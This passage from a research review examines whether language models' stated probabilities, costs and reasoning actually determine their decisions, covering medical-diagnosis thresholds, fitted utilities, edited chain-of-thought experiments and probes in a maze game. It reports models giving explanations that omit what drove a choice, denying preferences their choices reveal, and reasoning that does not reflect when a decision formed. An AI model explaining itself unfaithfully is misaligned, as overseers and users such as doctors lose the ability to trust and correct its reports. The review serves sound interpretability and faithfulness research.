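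The models' beliefs may have changed instead. The number appeared in the prompt as an estimate with no source, so a model could treat it as evidence independent of its own estimate. If both estimates were 0.70, combining them would give about 0.84, assuming that illness and health were equally likely at the start. The model would then defer less often even if its utilities stayed the same.

### Telling a model which costs to use

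A user who can't rely on the costs a model reports can try supplying their own. Yamin and colleagues added costs for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral to the decision prompt, then inferred the costs again from the new decisions. They measured progress towards the requested cost ratio on a logarithmic scale, so a model that starts at 1.5 is halfway to a requested 6 when it reaches 3, because each step doubles the ratio.

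The inferred ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many fell short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to move 80% to 120% of the way to the target, but its ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot. Movement in the wrong direction was more common for the penalty on a missed case than for the penalty on deferring.

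A hospital that asks for a ratio of 6 wants a threshold of 1/7, or about 0.14. If the model only partly complies and acts on a ratio of 3, its threshold is 0.25, and it will miss patients whose risk falls between the two thresholds. A doctor reading the prompt would see the requested ratio and have no reason to suspect this.

The inferred costs help predict when such instructions are useful. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each model would gain if it fully adopted the requested costs and kept its stated probabilities. The correlation between these predicted gains and the actual gains was 0.56. Much of the remaining error arose because models only partly adopted the costs.

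Vaguer instructions also control the direction of a change better than its size. In their study of gambles, Wang and colleagues gave the six models a 13-question test of risk tolerance, with prompts that encouraged boldness or caution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 26 with a plain prompt, 42 with a bold one and 15 with a cautious one, and the other models' scores moved in the same directions. But Wang and colleagues found that prompting made qualitative rather than precise changes, and that further training more reliably produced a chosen utility function.

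### Utilities fitted from pairwise comparisons

Diagnosis involves only a few trade-offs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models value more generally, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which it preferred, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because some models favour whichever option comes first.

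DeLLMa used a Bradley-Terry model to turn rankings into utilities. Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian model*, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the subscripts show which outcome each mean and variance belongs to. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

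More capable models' answers fitted such utilities better. The largest ones almost never produced a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Their utilities for gambles also came closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected-utility theory requires.

To compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, saving one life in the first has the same utility as saving ten in the second, since ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, one Japanese life had about the same utility for GPT-4o as ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues add that asking the same model outright may produce a denial of any such preference.

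Both answers come from asking the model a question, and Mazeika and colleagues describe the forced choices as mainly *stated* preferences. Their evidence that utilities guide behaviour comes from open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance for a long list of paintings, but these choices are still hypothetical.

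A good fit also doesn't show what produced the choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews theorems showing that choices fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy certain consistency rules. Many different functions can fit the same finite set of choices, and the rules don't limit what the function rewards. GPT-4o's exchange rates therefore summarize its answers, but further experiments are needed to test whether they predict anything else it does.

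### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, first chose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the others, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

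Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with entries written for one in the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair without seeing the promised outcome. As a check on the method, the researchers also made changes to the prompt that had nothing to do with the fitted utilities:

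| Change to the prompt | Share of wins after the change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| An added appeal for effort | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from the preferred outcome, but 25 showed a clear benefit from the appeal for effort. Each combination had about 300 pairs, so an effect of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed in any one of them. The pooled result from 8,400 pairs makes a large general effect very unlikely.

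The other changes rule out several simple explanations. The judges could evidently recognize better writing, and the models could produce it. The models also responded to the sentence about the sponsor, because their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger effects, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't improve the models' work compared with a prompt with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays also made no difference.

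Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model. But their experiment measures effort, and a utility can guide a choice between options without affecting effort. A model trained to write well for every user may do equally good work for any acceptable cause and still pick one cause over another when asked to choose. The result is therefore weak evidence about the inferred costs of a diagnosis, which describe a choice. It does show that users shouldn't assume a model will work harder for an outcome just because it scores that outcome highly.

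*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences between entities predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

### General principles and particular cases

Users are more likely to ask a model about its principles than about its utilities. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases. They then gave the models concrete cases in which each option represented a principle. For example, a model that endorses a principle in nine of the ten paraphrases but follows it in half of the cases has a deviation of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1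 and 0.36 for Gemini. Claude gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers couldn't calculate its deviation.

Some of these deviations depend on how the researchers matched principles to cases. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It had a self-driving car swerve into one pedestrian to avoid five, but kept the car on course when swerving would have hit two people. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a departure from the principle of saving the most lives. But the general question mentioned only one death, so the model's answers don't contradict each other.

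Another case is better evidence of an unfaithful explanation. GPT-4.1 played a man called Peter and chose a very attractive partner over a better-paid one of average looks. It then played Kate, a woman with the same looks and income, and chose the better-paid man. When asked why, it cited long-term compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that these cases don't reveal preferences, because they are hypothetical and the model's choice has no consequences. In their own experiments, 20 models had to begin the task they had chosen. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models were more likely to pick the shorter one when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. The objection is weaker for the medical study, because a model that reads a patient's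 description and writes a diagnosis is doing the same task whether or not the patient exists.

The order of the options can still affect models' choices when they have to carry those choices out. Six of the 20 models strongly preferred one position in the prompt, either first or second. Between two equally attractive questions, they would have chosen the one in their favoured position at least 76% of the time. Researchers who ignored this could mistake an effect of order for a preference between the questions.

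### Changing the answer options

Forced choices also hide whether a model is indifferent between the options. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then inferred a second ranking of the same values from up to 3,000 moral dilemmas. The two rankings have a correlation of 1 if they put the values in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

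When the models had to choose in both parts, the correlations varied widely. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The model and the dilemmas were the same, so most of its apparent inconsistency came from having to rank values even when it had no clear preference between them.

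When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlations fell, to near zero or below for many models. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, and a ranking based on the few remaining choices is mostly noise, so the low correlations don't show that the models acted against their stated values. No single figure from these experiments measures the gap between what a model states and what it chooses.

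Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring each model's choices closer to its stated ranking by putting that ranking in its instructions. A few models then followed the ranking more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which a similar method improved agreement by about 23% for a set of three values but only 4% for a set of six.

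### Errors that look like preferences

Changing a task's description can also alter revealed preferences. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), at the US Federal Reserve, had models divide money between themselves and others. Most models favoured equal splits, which implied a stronger dislike of inequality than people show in similar experiments. When the social context was hidden, their choices moved towards maximizing the payoff. A utility function inferred under one description may therefore not apply under another, as with the written probabilities in the medical study.

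An analyst who assumes that a model always works out the best action will interpret its mistakes as preferences. For example, in a game where players contribute to a shared fund over several rounds, a model that considers only the current round may contribute little and look selfish. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses this problem by estimating preferences together with likely sources of error, such as short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action.

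The same ambiguity affects the medical results. A model might report a ratio of 10 because that is the trade-off it was trained to respect, and then fail to convert it into a threshold of 0.09. This is plausible because models often failed to apply a ratio even when the prompt contained it. The remedy would then be better calculation, perhaps by a program, rather than a change in the model's values. The reported ratio would still explain the decisions poorly, because a doctor who relied on it would expect a diagnosis at a probability of 0.30 and not get one.

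Abels and colleagues also tested whether estimated preferences could predict models' choices in three such games. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests in economics and psychology didn't do so consistently, but preferences estimated from one game helped to predict choices in the other two. This suggests that the models' choices reflect fairly stable trade-offs that the tests miss, although the games also resemble each other more than they resemble the tests.

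## What happens to the decision when the stated intermediate values are edited

The intermediate values a model states can agree with its decision without having influenced it. Researchers can test for influence directly by editing one of these values and checking whether the decision changes as the new value requires.

### What an edit should change

Suppose the model in the patient case writes a probability of 0.30 and losses of 5 and 1 before it decides. An experimenter can stop the model at that point, change one number and let it continue.

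| Edit | Expected cost of diagnosing | Expected cost of not diagnosing | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.5 | Diagnose |
| Probability from 0.30 to 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Do not diagnose |
| Probability from 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.4 | 3.0 | Diagnose |
| Cost of a missed case from 5 to 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Do not diagnose |

If a decision depends on the written numbers, it must match the last column after every edit. Raising the probability to 0.60 is a control, because a model might change its decision after any disturbance to its text. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to act or abstain. Cutting their reasoning short changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. *Why2Speak* attributes much of this to the disrupted format, although the filler also removed more of the reasoning.

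Even if editing the number flips the decision, other factors may also influence it. To check for them, the experimenter could write in many different probabilities for each patient and record where the decision switches. If it switches at about 0.17 for everyone, the written numbers account for the decision. If it switches at 0.10 for patients whose record mentions another doctor's suspicion and at 0.40 for the rest, that mention affects the decision in a way the written numbers don't reflect.

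If the decision doesn't flip, the model may have ignored the edited value of 0.10 or miscalculated the costs. It may also have gone back to its own estimate because 0.10 doesn't fit the patient's record. If the model writes that it is rejecting 0.10, its text still explains the decision.

In an early study of edited reasoning, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's written reasoning and let it continue. The mistakes often changed its answers to algebra problems but rarely changed its answers to easy science questions. Later studies have also edited larger pieces of text. For example, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that, in grid-world games, transplanted reasoning moved models towards the action it supported.

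### Checklists, queries and program traces

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which a fixed rule turns an *intermediate structure*, such as a checklist, into the answer. After any edit to the structure, there is therefore exactly one correct answer.

In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight checklist items true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then labels the claim supported or refuted. In TabFact, it writes a query that checks a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it traces the variables of a short program line by line and then gives the program's output.

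The model first writes the structure and the answer. If the structure is wrong, the researchers replace it with the right one (a *correction*). If it is right, they introduce an error that changes the answer (a *counterfactual edit*). They then place the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, and the model adds only the final answer. The original question stays in the prompt.

In one RiceChem example, Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of these items to false, the model gave a 6, so it followed the edit. In a CRUXEval example, a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. If the researchers change the trace to y = 7, a model that follows it will answer 14, while a model that works from the code will still answer 8.

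Somov and colleagues calculate two scores. If C is the fixed rule, m the model's structure and y its answer, and an asterisk marks their values after the edit, the scores over N cases are

$$F_{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i = C(m_i)\right]$$

$$F_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i = C(m_i) \text{ and } y_i^{*} = C(m_i^{*})\right]$$

where **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first score is how often the model's answer agrees with its own structure. The second is how often the answer agrees both before and after the edit. A large gap between the two means that answers which seemed to follow from the structure often stopped doing so once the structure changed.

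The researchers tested 12 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. They put the average gap at 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four datasets. Averaging their results over all 12 models gives nearly the same figures (the gaps come from unrounded averages):

| | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit | Agreement both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
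| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 |

The gap overstates how much models resist edits, because it compares how often a model agrees with the original structure with how often it agrees both before and after the edit. Suppose a model applies the rule correctly 80% of the time on both original and edited structures. If its errors are independent, it will agree both times in 64% of cases, which leaves a gap of 16 points even if it doesn't resist edits at all.

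Comparing agreement before and after the edit avoids this problem. Agreement fell only slightly on RiceChem, but by about 15 points on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval. It rose on TabFact, probably because the models' own queries were often faulty, while the edits were made to correct queries.

### Answers that don't need the structure

Models depended less on the structure when they could answer directly from the input. On CRUXEval, the largest Qwen model could work out the output from the code. It agreed with its own trace 74% of the time but with the edited trace only 17% of the time. Most of the smaller models followed edited traces more often.

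On AVeriTeC, the models gave the correct verdict 82% of the time without a checklist. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models had gaps of 40 and 35 points there, compared with 10 and 11 for two small Falcon models. RiceChem differs because the grade depends on how many items the rubric contains and which ones the student satisfied. The three largest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points on RiceChem.

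The patient case resembles AVeriTeC more than RiceChem, because the patient's record stays in the prompt and a model can diagnose directly from the symptoms, whatever probability the text contains.

Most models also followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was largest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. This matters because a doctor who changes a model's probability is usually trying to correct it. But the two kinds of edit apply to different cases. Corrections apply to cases where the model got the structure wrong, which are probably harder, and whatever misled the model is still in the prompt when it answers again. A fairer comparison would use equally difficult cases for both kinds of edit.

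### Miscalculating and ignoring

A model that gives the wrong answer after an edit may have read the new structure correctly but applied the rule incorrectly. Somov and colleagues tried to remove this possibility by giving eight models a tool, an ordinary program that applies the rule. Each model copied the structure into a request to the tool, and the tool's result counted as the answer.

The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and dataset. Two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on RiceChem, where they had trouble writing valid requests. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's original gap on AVeriTeC as 63 points in this comparison and 41 in the main results.

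Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the calculation. However, the tool also prevents the model from answering directly from the input, so the same improvement would appear if the models had been ignoring the structure. For CRUXEval, the researchers favour the explanation that the models ignored the structure, because those best at reading code were among the worst at following edited traces. A model that can run a whole program from its code should be able to do a single step such as doubling 7, so difficulty with the calculation seems an unlikely cause there.

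The scores count an ignored edit and an arithmetic error alike as failures, but the wrong answers would help to distinguish them. In the program with the edited value of 7, an answer of 8 suggests that the model ignored the edit, and an answer of 13 suggests that it made an arithmetic error.

In the patient case, both failures produce the same diagnosis, so the experimenter would need to have the model write out the expected costs after the edit. If it writes 0.9 and 0.5 and still diagnoses the disease, arithmetic isn't the problem. The experimenter could also remove the patient's record and leave only the numbers. Moon's experiment with supplied probabilities did something similar, and the models followed the threshold better without the question, which suggests that the question had been distracting them. They still followed the threshold poorly, so they also had trouble applying the rule.

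The tool made the answers more faithful but often less accurate. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, and rose by one point on RiceChem. A model that answers directly can get the right answer despite a faulty structure, but a program that applies the rule to the same structure will get it wrong. Invalid requests to the tool may also have lowered accuracy.

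### Stronger instructions and training

Somov and colleagues also told the models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should trust it over the rest of the prompt. In the strongest version of this instruction, they called the structure the "ultimate truth", even where it contradicted common sense.

Separately, they trained two models with *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of responses to make one kind more likely than another. Here the preferred response followed the edited structure and the other kept the original answer. The table shows how often these models' answers agreed with the structure both before and after the edit:

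| | Qwen-3 8B: ordinary prompt | Strongest prompt | Training | Llama-3.1 8B: ordinary prompt | Strongest prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52% | 63% | 73% | 27% | 17% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 31% | 21% | 29% | 26% | 35% | 29% |
| TabFact | 19% | 19% | 26% | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| CRUXEval | 30% | 30% | 37% | 22% | 25% | 34% |

They conclude that stronger prompts help little and training helps substantially, but their other results complicate both conclusions. On AVeriTeC, the strongest prompt raised Qwen-3 32B's score from 50% to 76% and Llama-3.1 70B's from 59% to 75%. For the largest Qwen model, accuracy on these two-way verdicts fell from 40% to zero. That is far worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving its verdict in the expected format.

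The training seems to have improved Qwen-3 8B's performance on the tasks more than its tendency to follow edits. On RiceChem, its agreement before the edit rose from 63% to 86%, and its gap grew slightly, from 11 to 13 points. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but its gap grew from 41 to 64 points. Llama's improvement on CRUXEval varied widely between training runs.

*LIFT* (2025) proposes similar training for free-form reasoning. It replaces a reasoning step with a counterfactual statement and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. It then fine-tunes the model to make its answers depend more on its reasoning steps.

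A probability is harder to use than the structures in these experiments because the model has to combine 0.10 with two costs to reach a decision, whereas it can get a grade by counting true items. Yamin and colleagues came closer to the patient case by putting probabilities in the decision prompt, but they presented the number as an outside estimate rather than as the model's own text.

### Editing numbers in easy and hard problems

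In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, changed a number or an arithmetic sign in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. Because the model had solved every problem before the edit, a wrong answer usually meant that it had followed the edit.

The edits led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, but in 64.5% on harder problems with several arithmetic steps. The size of the change hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number had nearly the same effect as doubling it and adding 3. The edits had much less effect on logic and counting problems, where the answer didn't depend on the edited numbers in the same way.

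When Gemma reached the right answer despite an edit, it was often unclear whether it had ignored the error or corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to classify these cases, and small changes to that model's instructions changed the share of edits classified as silently ignored from 4% to 89%. The number of wrong answers didn't depend on these instructions.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, show why difficulty might matter. They trained a small model to multiply large numbers, which it couldn't do reliably without writing the steps. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451. Many failed edits involved multiplying by 0 or 1. For instance, the model had learned to copy the other number when multiplying by 1, so changing a carried digit had no effect.

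If the same pattern holds for medical decisions, changing a stated value from 0.30 to 0.10 will have the most effect when the model can't easily judge the patient from the record. When a scan is nearly conclusive, the model may give the same diagnosis whatever number the doctor writes. In difficult cases, it would be more likely to follow the doctor's number, including when the doctor is wrong.

### Editing the drafts of reasoning models

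Somov and colleagues turned off reasoning mode in the Qwen models and made every model answer immediately after the edited structure. A reasoning model normally writes a long draft before it answers, which gives it a chance to notice an edit and return to the evidence. Jia and Mu found signs of this in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Edits led it to a wrong answer in 3% to 17% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 4% to 41% for Gemma.

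Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted misleading steps into the drafts of six open reasoning models. One such step relabeled the multiple-choice options, so that option A became option B. A model passed if it changed its answer to match the new labels, or if it pointed out the error and kept its answer.

On graduate-level science questions, the models passed 46% to 58% of the time, averaged over several kinds of inserted step. They usually did better when the step was worded as a reconsideration instead of an ordinary next step. With the changed labels, QwQ-32B passed 69% of the time when the step was worded as a reconsideration and 40% when it was worded as an ordinary next step. A doctor who replaces a number without comment may therefore have less effect on the decision than one who adds a sentence saying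 the earlier estimate was wrong.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed arguments at the start of the drafts of 12 open reasoning models. They classed 49.7% of the results as unfaithful, mostly because parts of the output contradicted each other without explanation. For example, a model might accept the flawed argument in its draft but return to the correct option in its final answer. The models were faithful in 24% of coding cases, 28% of mathematics cases and 70% of legal cases.

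Under the strict definition behind these figures, a model that identifies the flaw, rejects it and keeps its original answer still counts as unfaithful, because neither its conclusion nor its answer changed. Xiong and colleagues would count the same behaviour as faithful. This difference matters most in mathematics and coding, where a capable model has good reason to reject a flawed step.

Models became less faithful when reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, was added after training on worked examples. Faithfulness fell from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rewards depend on the final answer and its format, not on whether the answer is consistent with the reasoning.

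Researchers can't easily run these tests on the leading commercial models. Han and colleagues note that some providers use digital signatures to detect changes to the reasoning text. When Han's team placed the flawed reasoning in an ordinary conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models.

### Editing what counts as a good outcome

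A user who accepts a model's probabilities but disagrees with its values may want to change only the values. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an extreme version of such a change by reversing the criterion that a model used to judge answers in health conversations. For example, if the original criterion favoured answers that recommend seeing a doctor, the reversed one would favour answers that don't. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed in only 16.8% of pairs in one set and 32.2% in another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite the researchers' manual check.

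He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, move the values into a formula outside the model. For a loan application, a language model lists relevant factors, such as credit history and stable employment, and says how likely approval would be under many combinations of them. A program fits a formula to these answers:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = b + \sum_{j} w_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} v_{jk}\, x_j x_k$$

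Here x_j is 1 if factor j is favourable and 0 if it isn't, w_j is the factor's weight, and v_jk accounts for the combination of factors j and k. The constant b sets the starting level, and the first equation converts the total, s, into a probability. A user can edit any weight. In one example, removing credit history from the formula raised the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%.

Written instructions were much less effective. When He and colleagues told three Qwen models to disregard a factor, its influence fell by only 6% to 43%, depending on the model and the prompting method. When they told the models how many times as much one factor should matter as another, the resulting ratio was off by 63% to 95% on average. In a separate user study, experts corrected 38% of the formula's errors by editing its weights, while equivalent written feedback to a model using chain-of-thought corrected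 12%.

When a program calculates the result from the stated values, as in DeLLMa, edits to those values change the result exactly as the formula specifies. But the language model still labels each factor as favourable or unfavourable for each applicant. If a poor credit history leads it to label "stable employment" as unfavourable, credit history will still affect the decision through the employment label, even after the user sets the weight for credit history to zero.

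## When the decision forms inside the model, compared with what it reports

Editing a model's text can show whether the written numbers influence the decision, but not when the decision formed or what information the model had at the time. To find out, researchers interrupt the reasoning to ask for an immediate answer, and use probes to read the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes at each word as it processes text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* combines both methods in a small game where the best decision is always known.

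### A key, a door and four moves

The game is a maze on a 9 by 9 grid. gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it receives a text drawing of the whole grid and a note of whether it holds the key. It then reasons in writing and moves left, right, up or down. It has no memory of earlier steps, but the prompt contains everything it needs to choose a move.

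The researchers collected 3,194 decisions from 200 games. They trained probes to read the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. One set of probes read the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) of the prompt, before any reasoning. The other read the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before the move. The researchers multiplied the probes' probabilities to get a probability for each possible state of the game, and they treat this distribution as the model's belief.

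They inferred the model's values from its moves using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which gives each state a value and assumes that the model tends to move towards higher-valued states. The formula has the same form as the logit model that Yamin and colleagues fitted to medical decisions.

The inferred values describe the model's choices poorly. In states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. In a related maze with four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4% of the model's moves but 96.0% of the best moves. The activations therefore contained enough information to pick out good moves, even though the model often didn't make them.

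### Splitting a bad move into two losses

In this invented example, the model is in cell A or cell B and can move left or right. The first two columns give the value of each move in each cell. The other two give each move's expected value under a fairly confident belief about which cell it is in and under a less confident one.

| | In cell A | In cell B | A has probability 0.8 | A has probability 0.6 |
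|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Right | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Best move for the true cell | 10 | 8 | 9.6 | 9.2 |

If A has a probability of 0.8 and the model moves right, it loses 3.2 compared with moving left, the better move given its belief. This loss is the *belief-action gap*. Moving left would still earn 1.6 less on average than choosing with full knowledge of the cell, and this second loss is the *value of knowing the state*. The total regret is 4.8. In general, for a chosen move a,

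$$\text{regret} = \underbrace{\max_b EU(b) - EU(a)}_{\text{belief-action gap}} + \underbrace{\sum_\theta P(\theta) \max_b u(b,\theta) - \max_b EU(b)}_{\text{value of knowing the state}}$$

Here u(b, θ) is the value of the state reached by playing move b in state θ. A large gap means the model acted against its own beliefs and values, while a large value of knowing the state means it lacked information that would have changed the best move.

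Across all decisions, reasoning reduced the gap but raised the value of knowing the state:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The beliefs the probes decoded also became less precise after reasoning. In states the probes hadn't seen in training, they identified the model's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Their accuracy about the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the model's beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

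The numbers support this conclusion only weakly, because a vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. Suppose the model in the example moves right both times, but the probability it assigns to cell A drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The gap falls from 3.2 to 0.4 and the value of knowing the state doubles from 1.6 to 3.2, even though the move is the same. The study's results show the same pattern. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning. The later values predicted the moves better, which tends to make those moves look more consistent. Scoring both sets of moves with the same beliefs and values would remove both problems.

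The less precise beliefs may not mean the model lost track of the game. In 15 states, the researchers asked it directly whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, and it was right every time. Their probes got the same facts right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether the activations came from before or after reasoning. The grid is still in the prompt, so the model can look up its position again without storing it in the few tokens the probes read.

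### When the preferred move settles

For 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points and made the model choose a move immediately. The *commitment point* is the earliest of these points after which the preferred move never changes. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning, typically with more than 500 tokens remaining.

In 753 of the decisions, the researchers also found a written commitment, which is a concluding sentence that named the final move and was not followed by any mention of a different one. The preferred move settled before this sentence in all but one case (99.87%), by a median of 523 tokens, so a reader would probably place the decision too late. The share of sentences that described the grid fell from 68% before the commitment point to 29% after it, while the share that worked on the problem rose from 25% to 45%.

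However, the strict standard for a written commitment makes the lead look longer. In 63% of all decisions, the text had already mentioned a possible move by the commitment point. The model also settled gradually, changing its preferred move six times on average before committing. Even when it gave its final move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change again. Every decision has a commitment point by definition, because one of the changes has to be the last.

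In the patient case, suppose a model would diagnose the disease if interrupted halfway through its reasoning, but writes "0.30" only near the end. The written number can't have created the preference for that diagnosis, and at most can confirm or overturn it.

### Changes of mind without a change in the reported state

If a model's stated beliefs explain its decisions, the beliefs should usually change when the decisions do. The researchers tested this in 46 decisions by asking the model six questions after each sentence of reasoning. Four were about whether the neighbouring cells were walls, and two were about the key and the door.

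The preferred move changed 682 times. At least one answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases (2.1%). The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those switches. Around the commitment point, the answers became slightly more certain, but their accuracy rose only from 82.8% to 83.0%.

This result is weaker than it seems because none of the questions was about the route, and planning a route is the main difficulty when the whole grid is in the prompt. Detecting a dead end five moves ahead would justify a change of direction, but it should not change the model's answers about the neighbouring cells. The count also misses changes in confidence, such as when the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

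The answers did carry some information about what the model would do next. The researchers tried to predict when the model would switch from preferring a good move to preferring a worse one within three sentences. Predictions based on the model's behaviour had an average precision of 0.273, and adding the answers raised it to 0.334. Random guesses had an average precision of 0.066.

In three decisions, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. A medical model would make the same kind of mistake if it prescribed penicillin and then correctly answered that the patient was allergic to it. Three cases can't show how common such mistakes are. The question may also have prompted the model to check something it hadn't checked when deciding.

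### Commitment in easier and harder questions

Models also commit early when answering ordinary test questions. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested gpt-oss-20b and two other open reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced an answer and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. For gpt-oss-20b, this largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

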